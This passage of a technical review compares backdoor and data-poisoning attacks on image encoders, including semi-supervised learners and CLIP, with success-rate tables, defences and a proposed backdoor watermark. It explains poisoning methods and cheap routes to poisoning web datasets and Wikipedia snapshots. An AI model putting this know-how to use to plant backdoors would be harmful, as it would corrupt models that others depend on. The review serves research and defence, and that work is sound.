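CorruptEncoder needs only three reference images, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the downstream tasks, and a target class in each, before pre-training begins. Liu and colleagues assume the same for PoisonedEncoder. In their experiments, they took its 50 reference images from the test images of the downstream dataset. The classifier had not trained on these images, but they came from the same source as its training images. Liu and colleagues say that an attacker could collect reference images from the internet instead. Those would probably match the victim's data less closely.

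An attacker who is unsure about the downstream task can target several. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues attacked three tasks at once and got the same success rates as when they attacked each separately. But they used a poisoning rate of 1% for each task, and success fell when they split a total of 1% across the three tasks.

### Does the target class have to be in the data?

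Dai and colleagues suggest that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed in their tests because both rely on another hidden assumption, that the target class is absent from the pre-training data. Otherwise, they argue, the many clean pictures of that class interfere with the association that the poisoned ones are meant to create. If they are right, the attacker has to know that a scraped dataset lacks the target class, which is difficult without seeing the data.

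The original results don't fit this explanation, so the reason for the two failures is still unclear. CorruptEncoder had a 96% success rate when the pre-training data and the downstream task had the same 100 classes. PoisonedEncoder succeeded in 80% of trials on STL10 with encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. Noisy Alignment, which also combines pictures, succeeded more than 88% of the time in Dai and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, where the target class was present.

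The remaining targeted attacks in the table assume that the pre-training data contains the target class. The downstream classifier must also have that class for the attack to produce a targeted result. If it doesn't, the attacker can't choose the classifier's answer but may still make it less accurate. Li and colleagues used CTRL to backdoor an encoder trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-100, then built a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The classifier labeled 55.7% of ordinary images correctly but only 20.5% of triggered ones.

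Knowledge of the training method matters less, at least in theory. Most of these attackers don't know the victim's network or loss function, but they rely on the victim using certain augmentations, such as cropping. BLTO is the exception, because the attacker simulates the training. Dai and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a substitute encoder of the same design as the victim's on clean pre-training data and poisoned images. Sun and colleagues conclude that the resulting trigger transfers to victims with other settings, so the match doesn't have to be exact. The attacker still needs suitable data and enough computing power to train encoders.

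### An attacker without labels

The targeted attackers all need to know which pictures show the target class. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker without this knowledge but with much more access to the data. This attacker has a complete copy of an unlabelled dataset that somebody else built, adds a trigger to a small share of the pictures and releases the altered copy.

In this scenario, the attacker shares an altered copy of a dataset through an unofficial download site. Such sites exist because official downloads can be slow or require permission. One proposed target is CEM500K, a collection of 500,000 electron-microscope images of cells. Someone who copies it can see every image but may not have the expertise to label any of them. Unlike an attacker who posts pictures and waits for a scraper, this attacker chooses exactly which images in the dataset carry the trigger. The attack still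 depends on victims downloading the altered copy.

A trigger spread over mixed classes has little effect, so the attacker has to poison pictures that resemble one another. Most of them will then belong to one class, even if the attacker can't name it. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing such pictures, clustering-based and contrastive selection, with random choice. On CIFAR-10, the most common class made up 11% of the random set, 87% of the clustering-based set and 90% of the contrastive set. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 2%, 94% and 99.7%.

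The poisoned images made up 6% of CIFAR-10 and 0.6% of ImageNet-100, which in both cases equals 60% of the size of one class. The table gives the success rates in percent for the class that attracted the most triggered images. Barlow Twins is another method that compares two views of an image without pushing different images apart.

| Dataset and method | Random choice | Clustering-based | Contrastive |
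|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 14.9 | 98.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 9.0 | 44.0 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 6.1 | 47.9 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins | 12.2 | 19.7 | 44.3 |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 1.2 | 40.3 | 74.5 |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.9 | 12.3 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 6.5 | 23.7 | 72.4 |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 0.9 | 19.8 | 73.9 |

Both kinds of selection beat random choice in every case. On ImageNet-100, contrastive selection was 34 to 54 points better than clustering-based selection, but on CIFAR-10 each did better with two of the four methods. Clustering-based selection also varied widely between runs. One class usually dominated the selected set, but in some runs the most common class made up only about 20% of it. The 99% in the first row seems to come from a favourable run, since its poisoned set has the same class share, 86.93%, as the set Wang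 and colleagues use elsewhere to illustrate good clustering.

With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, both kinds of selection kept the attack's success rate above 50% at every poisoning rate from 2% to 10%. Even 2% is twice the poisoning rate that CTRL used.

To measure how much the missing labels weakened the attack, Wang and colleagues repeated it on SimCLR with access to labels. They kept the trigger and poisoning rate the same but took every poisoned picture from the class that had dominated the selection made without labels.

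| Dataset | Selection | Success without labels | Success with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering-based | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustering-based | 40.3% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 74.5% | 75.0% |

The reported gap of less than one percentage point for contrastive selection holds on ImageNet-100, but the gap on CIFAR-10 is seven points. Clustering-based selection loses 13 points on ImageNet-100. An attacker without labels can still get most of the effect if they don't mind which class the triggered images are assigned to.

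These attackers cannot choose the target class, because the model assigns triggered images to whichever class dominates the selected set. This matters little to an attacker who only wants the model to fail. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87% on clean images to 11% on triggered ones after clustering-based selection, but only from 87% to 69% after random selection. On ImageNet-100, it fell from 61% to 19% with contrastive selection and from 62% to 59% with random selection.

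Labels seem to matter even less to an attacker when the downstream classes differ from those in the pre-training data. Wang and colleagues pre-trained encoders on ImageNet-100 and used them to build classifiers for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on triggered images was 46% after the no-label attack and 48% after the attack of Saha and colleagues, which uses labels. Accuracy on clean images was 68% and 69%, respectively. Neither attacker could expect their target class to exist in the new task, so knowing that class beforehand was no advantage.

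The assumption that the attacker has no labels is realistic for electron-microscope images but not for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, which contain everyday objects that most people can recognise. Wang and colleagues pre-trained only on these two datasets. Finding images of the same class may be harder in specialised datasets, because images that an encoder represents similarly may differ in ways that matter to an expert.

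They also tested PatchSearch, a defence that Tejankar and colleagues designed to find poisoned images in unlabelled data. On ImageNet-100, it reduced the success rate of attacks using either kind of selection to about 2.4%, compared with 1.7% for the attack with labels.

### When the victim has a few labels

Semi-supervised learning lies between supervised and self-supervised learning. The victim trains on a small set of labelled examples that someone has checked and a large set of unchecked, unlabelled ones. The semi-supervised algorithm FixMatch reaches about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled pictures and 50,000 unlabelled ones. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2023) studies an attacker who can poison only the unlabelled data.

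The algorithms they attacked let the model guess labels for the unlabelled pictures and then train on its own guesses, called pseudo-labels. For one unlabelled picture, the basic version of this loss is

$$\mathbf{1}[q_{\hat{y}} \geq c]\,\left(-\log q_{\hat{y}}\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class that the model considers most likely, $q_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability it gives to that class, and $c$ is a confidence threshold. The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the model trains only on guesses that it is confident about. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a picture with a top probability of 0.97 counts and one with 0.80 doesn't.

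Suppose the attacker adds a trigger to unlabelled pictures of horses. Once the victim's model classifies them as horses with high confidence, it labels them "horse" and trains on them. The loss then includes the target-class term that is missing in self-supervised learning.

The model could learn the label from the horses alone, but Shejwalkar and colleagues think it relies on the trigger because a fixed pattern is easier to learn than the varied appearance of horses. They found that during FixMatch training on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose as more of the poisoned pictures received the pseudo-label "horse".

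The table gives their success rates in percent for five algorithms. The poisoning rate was 0.2%, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.1%.

| Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3 | 51.1 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| UDA | 81.5 | 95.5 | 57.1 | – |
| FixMatch | 88.1 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| FlexMatch | 87.9 | 50.1 | 49.8 | – |

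Fourteen of the 18 rates are above 80%, and clean accuracy mostly changed by less than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.2% means 100 images, compared with the 500 that CTRL needed to reach 62% to 85% on self-supervised encoders. The two attacks use different triggers, so not all of the difference comes from the labels, but the difference is what we would expect if pseudo-labels make the attacker's task easier.

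Poisoning more data didn't always make the attack more effective. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested poisoning rates between 0.1% and 0.5%, the attack was less effective at both extremes. They explain that if too many pictures are poisoned, some get the wrong pseudo-label, so the trigger appears with several classes and the model learns to ignore it. But in the self-supervised experiments of Saha and colleagues, doubling the rate made the attack much stronger.

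The abstract of the paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues describes a weak attacker "with no knowledge of the target SSL pipeline", where SSL stands for semi-supervised learning. But their threat model lets the attacker know the details of the training algorithm, though not the network design. It gives the attacker no data from the true distribution, yet the attack requires pictures of the target class. They also adjusted the strength of the trigger to the dataset and the algorithm. Because the victim is training a classifier for a known task, the attacker doesn't have to guess what classifier someone will later build.

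DeHiB, an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, assumes that the attacker can see the victim's labelled data, and it largely fails without that access. In one comparison, at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, it succeeded on 11% to 36% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with access to the labelled data. Without it, the success rate was about 1% for all five algorithms.

### Could poisoned data reach a real dataset?

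In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data in the training set themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could add such data.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, usually with a caption for each picture. Storing billions of pictures is expensive, and copyright and privacy rules can prevent the maintainers from distributing copies, so each user downloads the pictures from their original sites. The list stays the same, but whoever owns a domain can change what later users download from it, and some domains expire and go back on sale.

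Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets in 2022 and 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures from the web. The table shows what percentage of each of eight of the datasets an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. The percentages are lower bounds, and the last column is each percentage multiplied by the size of the dataset.

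| Dataset | Year | Pictures | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
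| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 200 |

The older datasets have a larger share of expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. Three more datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the study, had the same weakness.

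These figures show that access is cheap, but it may not be enough for the image attacks in this literature. The 0.5% rate used by Saha and colleagues would mean about two million pictures in LAION-400M, ten times what $1,000 would have bought. Of the eight datasets in the table, only FaceScrub has an available share of at least 0.5%. The patch attack hardly worked at 0.05%, the share available in LAION-400M. However, 0.05% was about 60 pictures in the experiment and would be 200,000 in LAION-400M, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the number matters at that scale.

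Carlini and colleagues consider 0.01% sufficient, based on earlier attacks on models that learn from pictures with captions. In their own test, they replaced 1,000 pictures in a local copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of it), left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the pictures and captions together. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the goal was to have a particular picture classified as a chosen object, and more than 90% of the time when the goal was to have one flagged as unsafe. The test used targeted poisoning without a trigger, and the captions gave the model information that an encoder trained on images alone doesn't get. The results are therefore strong evidence that poisoning a small amount of web data can do harm, but not that poisoning the same amount could plant a backdoor in an image-only encoder.

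This attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain has changed owners. To find out how many people still download them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and recorded the requests without sending any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. People rarely downloaded the largest datasets in full, but often used smaller collections drawn from them.

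Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. In CC-3M, they compared pictures by visual similarity on domains with more than ten pictures and found one such domain. Its owner was a company that holds domain names for resale and answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 180 million pictures had changed in some way since the dataset's release. They checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time, but their search covered only two datasets and one way of poisoning them.

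Attackers can also exploit Wikipedia, which many language models learn from, because developers train on periodic snapshots instead of the live site. A malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if volunteers remove it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For the 35 other languages they examined, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%, and 22 were higher than the estimate for English. Carlini and colleagues expect edit limits and account bans to keep the real share well below these estimates.

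### Remedies and their limits

The main remedy for changed pictures is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, so a user can compare hashes and discard pictures that don't match the maintainer's record. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, hashes became available for six of the ten datasets: Conceptual 12M, CC-3M and the four LAION datasets. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they recorded.

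The hashes help only if people check them. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could verify them. Checking also removes many harmless pictures, because websites resize and recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would discard more than 60% of the pictures still available.

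Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia save articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would remove 90% of malicious edits, up from 50%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Hashes could also expose the altered copy in Wang and colleagues' scenario, if the original dataset has official hashes and the user compares them. They don't protect against the attacker in Saha and colleagues' scenario, who posts poisoned pictures before the dataset is scraped. The maintainer would compute the hashes from the poisoned pictures, so every later download would match.

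## How much does success depend on the victim's data and training method?

Most published success rates come from the people who designed the attack, and each group chose its own data, target class and training settings. Dai and colleagues instead ran six data-only attacks under the same conditions. The victim trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs (complete passes through the data). The target class was "truck", and the attacker poisoned 1% of the training images, or 500. They repeated each attack with four training methods, then tested four of the six attacks on ImageNet-100.

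The table gives the attack success rates in percent. Chance is about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | CIFAR-10, BYOL | CIFAR-10, SimSiam | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack of Saha and colleagues | 13–39 | about 13 | about 39 | 13–39 | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 | Not tested |
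| CTRL | 97.9 | about 10 | about 66 | 93.2 | Near chance |
| CorruptEncoder | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 | Not tested |
| BLTO | 90.8 | 91–93 | 92.8 | 91–93 | About 10% lower than on CIFAR-10 |
| Noisy Alignment | near 100 | over 88 | near 100 | over 88 | Near 100, but about 85 with MoCo v2 |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 75% and 85%, so none of the attacks noticeably damaged the encoders. The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because each dataset seems to have had only one target class and the paper reports no repeated runs. Saha and colleagues showed that the choice of class and trigger can greatly affect the results.

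### The training method

CTRL depends most on the training method. Dai and colleagues suggest that it fails on MoCo v2 because that method uses a slowly updated second encoder, which may make training less sensitive to a faint, fixed pattern. But BYOL also has one, and CTRL reached 66% on BYOL. Unlike BYOL, MoCo v2 pushes different images apart, but SimCLR does too. CTRL did best on SimCLR, so neither feature alone explains the failure on MoCo v2.

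Augmentations may matter more, because blurring weakens CTRL. When Chen, Gui and colleagues left out blurring on CIFAR-10, CTRL's success rate rose from 13% to 68% with BYOL and to 69% with SimSiam. The rates in the re-evaluation are much closer to the rates without blurring, but Dai and colleagues don't list the victim's augmentations. With MoCo v2, CTRL reached 40% without blurring and 11% with it, so MoCo v2 doesn't always resist the attack.

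Noisy Alignment did better on CIFAR-10 in the re-evaluation than in the original tests by Chen, Gui and colleagues, even though they report using five times as many poisoned images. Training lasted twice as long in the re-evaluation, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

BLTO's consistency is harder to interpret because its trigger can work on encoders without a backdoor, and the re-evaluation does not report success rates for those encoders.

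### From small pictures to larger ones

With the same training method, SimCLR, CTRL's success rate was 98% on CIFAR-10 but about chance on ImageNet-100. The patch attack also failed on ImageNet-100. Dai and colleagues attribute both failures to image size. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and the ImageNet-100 images were 224, so a patch of fixed size covers much less of the larger image. They argue that CTRL's pattern also becomes too thinly spread for the encoder to learn.

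If they are right, the failure is partly due to how they transferred the triggers between datasets. Other groups had some success with both attacks on ImageNet-100, so the failure doesn't prove that the dataset is safer.

The encoders also differed in accuracy. Dai and colleagues report clean ImageNet-100 accuracies of 32% with MoCo v2, 43% with SimSiam, 46% with SimCLR and 51% with BYOL. Chen, Gui and colleagues' corresponding encoders were 66% to 80% accurate. Weaker encoders may have made the attacks harder, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Noisy Alignment and BLTO worked on encoders trained in the same set-up as the weaker ones.

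### The conflict over CorruptEncoder

CorruptEncoder's results conflict the most. Dai and colleagues blame the attack's lower success rate in their test on clean pictures of trucks in the pre-training data, but the attack originally succeeded 96.2% of the time with its target class present in pre-training. When Zhang and colleagues used a downstream task whose 100 classes were absent from pre-training, the rate was slightly lower, at 89.9%. These two rates are for different target classes, so they don't show that clean pictures of the target help the attack, but they also don't suggest that leaving them out helps.

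Chen, Gui and colleagues tested Noisy Alignment, which also relies on composite images, by pre-training encoders on ImageNet-100 and attacking them with reference images from other datasets.

| Source of the reference images | MoCo v2 | SimSiam | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 84.8% | 97.1% | 1% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 77.1% | 84.3% | 1% |
| STL-10 | 59.0% | 52.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 49.8% | 10% |

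With a different attack, the absence of the target class from the pre-training data again brought no advantage. Success fell, and it fell further when the images came from a different kind of dataset.

Three groups have tested CorruptEncoder or its improved version, CorruptEncoder+, with pre-training data that included the target class. Their experiments differ in many ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chen, Gui and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
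|---|---|---|---|
| Version | CorruptEncoder | CorruptEncoder+ | CorruptEncoder |
| Pre-training data | A 100-class subset of ImageNet | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Poisoned images | 650 (0.5%) | About 650 (0.5%) | 500 (1%) |
| Training method | MoCo v2 | Four methods | Four methods |
| Length of training | 200 epochs | 300 epochs | 600 epochs |
| Measurement | Linear classifier | Linear classifier | At the encoder level |
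| Success rate | 96.2% | 20–55% | About 10% |

Small pictures may not explain CorruptEncoder's poor results, even though it has to fit a cut-out object, a trigger and a background into each one. Noisy Alignment's composites work on CIFAR-10, and Liu and colleagues successfully attacked chosen photographs with composites of the same size.

Longer training may also explain lower success rates. When Chen, Gui and colleagues tracked CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100, its success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs with both MoCo v2 and BYOL, then often fell. They suspect that training the encoder to spread embeddings out gradually weakens the association between the trigger and the reference image. This explanation fits MoCo v2 better, because BYOL's loss has no explicit term for spreading embeddings out. CTRL's success rate showed a similar decline in their experiments, but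 it still reached 98% after 600 epochs in the re-evaluation.

The reference images could also be responsible, since the downstream classifier has to recognise them. Dai and colleagues don't identify the reference images they used, or say how they turned embeddings into class predictions when measuring success at the encoder level. They also didn't repeat the attack with trucks removed from CIFAR-10, which would have tested their explanation directly, so the cause of CorruptEncoder's failure remains unknown.

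PoisonedEncoder's failure is less puzzling because it was designed to target particular photographs. The re-evaluation doesn't report how the attack was adapted or which inputs were counted.

On its intended task, PoisonedEncoder depended only moderately on the victim's training. Liu and colleagues pre-trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL10, and the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials with SimCLR and six of ten with MoCo. With Tiny-ImageNet, it succeeded in seven trials with SimCLR and eight with MoCo. Across three network designs, it succeeded in seven to nine trials out of ten. A high learning rate in pre-training lowered the count to five, but also produced a less accurate encoder. With ten trials per setting, most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

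### A weak backdoor as a watermark

Dai and colleagues also noticed that triggered images have unusually similar embeddings, even when few of them end up in the target class. They propose using this similarity as a watermark. A dataset's owner adds a few images with a secret trigger before releasing the dataset. If the owner later suspects that someone trained a model on the data without permission, they can query the model with triggered images and check whether the embeddings are unusually similar.

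The owner selects *n* clean images from different classes and collects the model's outputs, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The average similarity over all pairs is

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

The owner then adds the trigger to the same images, calculates the new average $S'$, and compares the difference $\Delta = S' - S$ with a threshold. The outputs can be embeddings, class probabilities or just the predicted classes, depending on what the model's operator makes available.

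An example shows why this can work even when the attack fails. Suppose the clean embeddings have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, so $S$ is 0. Suppose also that the trigger adds the same component to each embedding, and that this component has length 0.5 and is at right angles to all of them. Any two triggered embeddings then have a cosine similarity of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. But each is closer to its original embedding, with a similarity of 0.89, than to the direction the trigger added, with a similarity of 0.45. A classifier might therefore label every image correctly, giving a success rate of zero, even though $\Delta$ is 0.2.

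The table shows $\Delta$ for embeddings. The first figure in each pair is for the encoder trained on the watermarked dataset, and the second is the highest value among three encoders trained on other datasets.

| Watermark | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch attack | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 0.31 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.00 |
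| CIFAR-10, BLTO | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.04 | 0.56 / 0.10 | 0.38 / 0.05 |
| ImageNet-100, BLTO | 0.22 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.10 |
| ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.02 | 0.51 / 0.03 | 0.60 / 0.03 |

The patch attack with MoCo v2 is the best example of a weak effect that is still useful. Its success rate was about 13%, barely above chance, but $\Delta$ was more than twice that of any unmarked encoder. But CTRL left no usable signal with MoCo v2, and on ImageNet-100 neither attack left one with any training method.

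A watermark is also less reliable when the owner sees only the classifier's output. Dai and colleagues describe the patch watermark on CIFAR-10 as clear at all three levels of output, but in their figures for class probabilities, an unmarked model scores higher than the watermarked one with both MoCo v2 and SimSiam. On ImageNet-100, neither BLTO nor Noisy Alignment worked reliably with predicted classes alone, because these were too coarse.

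An owner usually won't know which training method a suspect used, so one threshold has to work for all four methods. For BLTO on ImageNet-100, no threshold separates the embedding scores perfectly, because the watermarked MoCo v2 encoder scored 0.110 while an unmarked SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.119. The recommended thresholds also come from the same 16 models per setting (four watermarked and twelve unmarked) used to measure errors, so error rates on new models could be higher.

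BLTO scores high on unmarked encoders, which fits the earlier criticism that its trigger works without a backdoor. Part of its signal may therefore come from the trigger itself. The best control would be an encoder trained on a clean copy of the same dataset, but the comparison uses only encoders trained on other datasets.

The watermarks with the strongest signals are more visible than some weaker ones. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between two pictures, is 1 when they are identical. On CIFAR-10, the average SSIM between original and watermarked images was about 0.95 for CTRL and BLTO and 0.88 for the patch attack, but only 0.12 for Noisy Alignment, whose composites look very different from the originals. Clean accuracy mostly changed by less than two points. The clearest exception was the patch watermark on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, where downstream accuracy fell from 48.6%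 to 40.5% even though the backdoor didn't work.

Dai and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive a new task by adapting encoders trained on watermarked CIFAR-10 to STL10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With SimCLR, CTRL's $\Delta$ for class probabilities fell from 0.31 to 0.10 on STL10 and 0.12 on ImageNette. Noisy Alignment's went from 0.80 to 0.83 and 0.42, and BLTO's rose from 0.17 to 0.30 and 0.33. The researchers attribute BLTO's rise to a trigger closely tied to the target class's features. That may be right, but such a trigger could also be more effective on encoders without the watermark.

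### Encoders that fill in hidden parts

The re-evaluation covers only methods that compare two views of an image. It therefore leaves out MAE, which largely resisted the original patch attack. MAE uses masked image modelling, in which the network learns to predict hidden parts of an image.

Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, tested two such methods, MAE and CAE. MAE hides 75% of a picture and predicts the missing pixels. CAE hides 50% and predicts codes that another network assigns to the missing parts. The researchers trained both from scratch on 20 ImageNet classes, because training such large networks on the full dataset would have taken a lot of computation.

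They tested the patch attack of Saha and colleagues and a variant they designed to withstand masking. The table gives the share of triggered images assigned to the target class, first for the poisoned encoder and then for a clean one.

| Encoder and attack | CIFAR-10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, patch attack | 53.0% / 50.2% | 28.9% / 15.1% |
| MAE, variant | 98.9% / 57.0% | 97.7% / 17.5% |
| CAE, patch attack | 26.6% / 28.3% | 12.5% / 11.7% |
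| CAE, variant | 52.0% / 34.5% | 15.7% / 12.5% |

The patch attack barely worked on CIFAR-10. Its success rate with MAE was 53%, but a clean encoder already put half the triggered images in the target class. The variant is better evidence that poisoned data can backdoor MAE, especially on STL10, where a clean encoder put few triggered images in the target class. The variant also raised the success rate from 8.1% to 61.0% when the downstream task used the same 20 classes as pre-training.

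Shen and colleagues think the patch attack fails because masking often hides the trigger. This doesn't explain why CAE resisted the variant so much better than MAE, since CAE masks less of each picture. CAE also trained for only 100 epochs, compared with 200 for MAE, and predicts codes instead of pixels. We can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

The variant's success on MAE depended heavily on the trigger's appearance. Of four patterns tested on CIFAR-10, one achieved the 98.9% in the table and another 62.0%, against 53.8% for a clean encoder. A third reached 26.5%, below its clean rate of 34.8%. The last scored 0%, although a clean encoder put 57.6% of images with that trigger in the target class, so the backdoored encoder apparently responded to the pattern by moving images to other classes. Shen and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

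The attacker in the main tests also poisoned 4.5% of the data, which is about 90% of the target class because there are 20 classes of roughly equal size. So MAE is not immune, but the evidence for this comes from a small dataset in which nearly all of one class was poisoned.

### DINO and other large encoders

It is unclear how these results apply to the large encoders now in use. DINOv2, Meta's widely used image encoder, is trained both to match different views of an image and to predict hidden patches, but the attack studies have mostly tested these objectives separately. Dai and colleagues call DINOv2 a landmark of contrastive learning but use only ResNet-18 encoders themselves. Neither the re-evaluation nor the main papers on the six attacks appear to include a data-only test on a DINO encoder, though one may exist elsewhere.

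More recent work on large encoders often assumes a different attacker. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls pre-training and releases a backdoored encoder. It checks that encoder against trusted references, DINOv2 and CLIP (a model trained on pictures with captions). Because it assumes the references are clean, it doesn't show how easily someone could have poisoned them.

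The same paper does offer a reason to think results might carry over between large encoders. It compared eight independently trained models on ImageNet pictures and found that most of them largely agreed about which pictures resemble each other. Untrained networks of the same designs showed almost no agreement. But similar behaviour on clean pictures doesn't imply similar vulnerability to poison, since the proposed defence relies on a backdoored encoder disagreeing with the others when the trigger is present.

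Zhang and colleagues also pre-trained encoders on three more datasets: another 100-class subset of ImageNet, MS COCO (everyday photographs) and SUN397 (scenes). CorruptEncoder succeeded 93% to 97% of the time with MoCo v2 and 91% to nearly 100% with MSF. These datasets are more varied than CIFAR-10 but still far smaller than a web collection.

Liu and colleagues tested PoisonedEncoder on the full ImageNet dataset with a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 13,000 pictures. The attack succeeded in seven of ten trials on the two-class face-mask task. Pre-training the ten encoders took about five days, and the researchers lacked the computing power for more tests at that scale.

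## Do captions make image models easier to backdoor?

Many large image encoders learn from web pictures paired with their captions. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million such pairs. An attacker who poisons its training data can name the target class in a caption, which isn't possible when an encoder learns from pictures alone.

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which place their embeddings in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs and compares every picture with every caption. It makes a picture's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions. The loss is InfoNCE again, with the caption taking the place of the second view. For picture *i*, it is

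$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the cosine similarity between picture *i* and caption *k*, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A matching term compares each caption with all the pictures, and the full loss averages the two.

The finished model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder embeds it. The model then assigns a picture to the class whose description has the embedding most similar to the picture's. The user can also train a downstream classifier on the image embeddings without the text encoder, as with an image-only encoder.

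### The 2021 experiments

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), presented at ICLR 2022, was the first study of poisoning and backdoor attacks on models of this kind. The attacker adds a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data but does not control pre-training or the downstream classifier. Carlini and Terzis used two sets of captioned pictures from the web, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of the photo collection YFCC (15 million pairs).

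Some of the experiments tested targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger. Carlini and Terzis chose a picture at random, paired it with captions about a wrong class, and checked whether the trained model assigned the picture to that class. They repeated this with 32 models. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time in zero-shot classification with 1,000 classes.

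On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs gave a success rate of 20%. The poisoning rate was one in a million on both datasets, so the attack on YFCC used five times as many pairs and succeeded half as often. Carlini and Terzis still conclude that the larger dataset is not much harder to poison.

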